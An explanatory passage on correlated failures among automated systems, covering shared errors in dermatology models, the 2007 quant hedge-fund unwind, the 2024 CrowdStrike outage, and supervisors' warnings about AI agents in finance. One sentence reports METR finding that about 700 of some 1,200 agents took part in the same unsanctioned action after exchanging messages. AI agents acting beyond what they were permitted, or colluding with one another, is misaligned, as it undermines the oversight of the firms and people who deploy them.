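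For the darkest skin, both models were wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. For the lightest skin, they were both wrong 1.5 points less often. A patient with dark skin would have gained less from using the second model to check the first than a patient with light skin. The dermatologists' joint errors didn't vary significantly with skin tone. The experiment included only two models and two dermatologists, so it can't show how common this disparity between skin tones is.

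The companies hadn't disclosed how they built their systems, so Toups and colleagues couldn't test whether shared data or components caused the joint failures. Toups told Stanford HAI that the researchers also didn't know where customers had deployed the systems or who the users were. So they measured how commercial products performed on standard tests, not what happened to particular customers. The systems predate today's agents and did much narrower jobs.

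### Similar portfolios in August 2007

These tests measured each system's answers separately, but systems can also fail together because their actions affect one another. This happened to a group of hedge funds in August 2007. Like the software failure of July 2024 described below, it involved no language-model agents, but it is well documented.

The funds traded shares by statistical rules. A typical fund bought shares its rules ranked as underpriced and sold short a similar value of shares they ranked as overpriced. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. If the whole market rises or falls, gains on one half of the portfolio offset losses on the other, so the fund appears well protected. But many funds applied similar rules to the same prices and company accounts, so they held many of the same positions, and they had borrowed heavily to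 do so.

Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT reconstructed the episode later that year. They think at least one large fund or bank trading desk began to close out a portfolio in a hurry, perhaps because it needed cash or wanted to reduce risk after losses in another market. It had to sell the shares it owned, which lowered their prices, and buy back the shares it had sold short, which raised theirs. Every fund with a similar portfolio lost money on both halves. Some of those funds then had to reduce their own positions, which moved prices further against the rest.

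Khandani and Lo didn't have the funds' trading records, so this account is a hypothesis. They tested it partly by simulating a strategy that buys the previous day's worst-performing shares and sells short the best-performing ones. The strategy lost about 6.9 per cent from August 7 to August 9, then gained 5.9 per cent on August 10. The quick recovery supports their account, because prices should rebound when forced selling ends, whereas bad news about the companies would probably have had a lasting effect.

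Borrowing made the losses much worse. A fund with positions four times as large relative to its own capital would have lost about 27 per cent in three days. If it had then closed its positions to prevent further losses, it would also have missed most of the rebound.

The prices recovered after the selling pressure eased, so the funds' rules may have been right about what the shares were worth. The danger came from how many funds would have to sell at the same time, which no fund could see from its own portfolio and which testing each fund's rules for accuracy would not have revealed. Khandani and Lo considered the funds' use of quantitative methods incidental, since investors who had chosen the same shares by hand would have suffered the same losses. Similarly, trading agents on different base models could fail together if they held the same positions.

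### One faulty file in July 2024

The hedge funds shared a strategy, but in July 2024 about 8.5 million computers failed because they shared a piece of software. Falcon, a program made by the security company CrowdStrike, runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks, and an error there can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files describing new kinds of attack. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, it sent one that made the program fail.

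CrowdStrike later explained that the file required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. Earlier files had never required a specific value for the 21st item, so the mismatch had done no harm. CrowdStrike's automatic check missed the mismatch because it was mistakenly designed as if all 21 would be available.

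Computers failed as soon as they downloaded the file. Airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters in many countries lost the use of machines they depended on, and Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. Microsoft estimated that less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines were affected, but the disruption was disproportionate because so many large organizations used Falcon. Macs, Linux computers and Windows machines that were switched off at the time were unaffected.

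CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed couldn't start properly and download the correction. Staff had to restart them in a special mode and delete the file, often one machine at a time. By July 29, about 99 per cent of the usual number of Falcon installations on Windows were online again.

A staged release would have limited the damage without requiring anyone to use a different product. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers that crashed and waited for reports, only about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for such files.

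An update to a widely used base model could also change many agents at once. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion of this by a group that advises the Bank and the FCA. Its members said that suppliers often make changes at short notice and that firms may have little control over them. They saw this dependence on suppliers as a possible source of correlated risk.

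A supplier that runs a model on its own servers could withdraw a bad update more easily than CrowdStrike could repair millions of computers. But a crash is obvious within minutes, whereas a model that misjudges a certain kind of loan application still returns plausible answers. Agents might refuse loans to thousands of people before anyone noticed, and restoring the old model wouldn't reverse those decisions.

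METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part in the same unsanctioned action. Because the agents had exchanged messages, it is unclear how much of this came from their shared training and how much from their influence on one another.

### What supervisors expect

Financial supervisors worry that AI could combine the kinds of failure seen in 2007 and 2024. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and worsen a crisis by acting alike. It also warned that a weakness in widely used models could cause many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. These warnings describe what could happen, not losses that AI agents have already caused.

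The committee returned to the subject in November 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), it considered what could happen if many agents responded to similar information or interacted across institutions. It concluded that more autonomous systems could amplify market volatility and shortages of ready money as their use spread in payments, trading and investment services. In Ross and colleagues' simulated stock market, agents that read the same false commentary drove the price away from its true value, which shows how similar information could have such an effect.

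Members of the consortium that advises the Bank and the FCA also warned that failures could be correlated within and between firms even if the underlying models differ. They pointed to the speed and autonomy of agents and to shared dependencies that give attackers a common target. For example, two banks might run agents on unrelated models but connect them to the same data service. If an attacker corrupted that service, both agents could make the same bad decision. The minutes record these warnings as the members' views, not the Bank's assessment.

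How soon such failures could happen depends on what firms allow agents to do. In the 2026 survey summarized by Lewis Silkin, 80 per cent of firms were using AI agents, but only 2 per cent had given any of them broad autonomy. Most agents recommended actions and left the decision to a person. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10 per cent of firms expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

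Human approval makes a fast chain reaction like the one in August 2007 less likely, but it removes shared errors only if people notice them. If fifty banks' agents all underrate the same kind of borrower and loan officers accept most recommendations, nearly all the banks will still reject those borrowers.

Ten respondents accounted for 43 per cent of the AI systems in the 2026 survey and 62 per cent of those that firms considered most important. A few large banks could therefore make an error widespread even if most smaller firms avoided it.

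Many financial supervisors don't collect the data they would need to detect shared errors among firms' AI systems. In a Cambridge survey reported by Global News, only 24 per cent of financial authorities gathered data on the industry's use of AI, and 43 per cent had no plans to start within two years. Even a count of which firms use which models would not show how often their systems make the same wrong decision about the same case, which is the evidence that matters most for shared errors.
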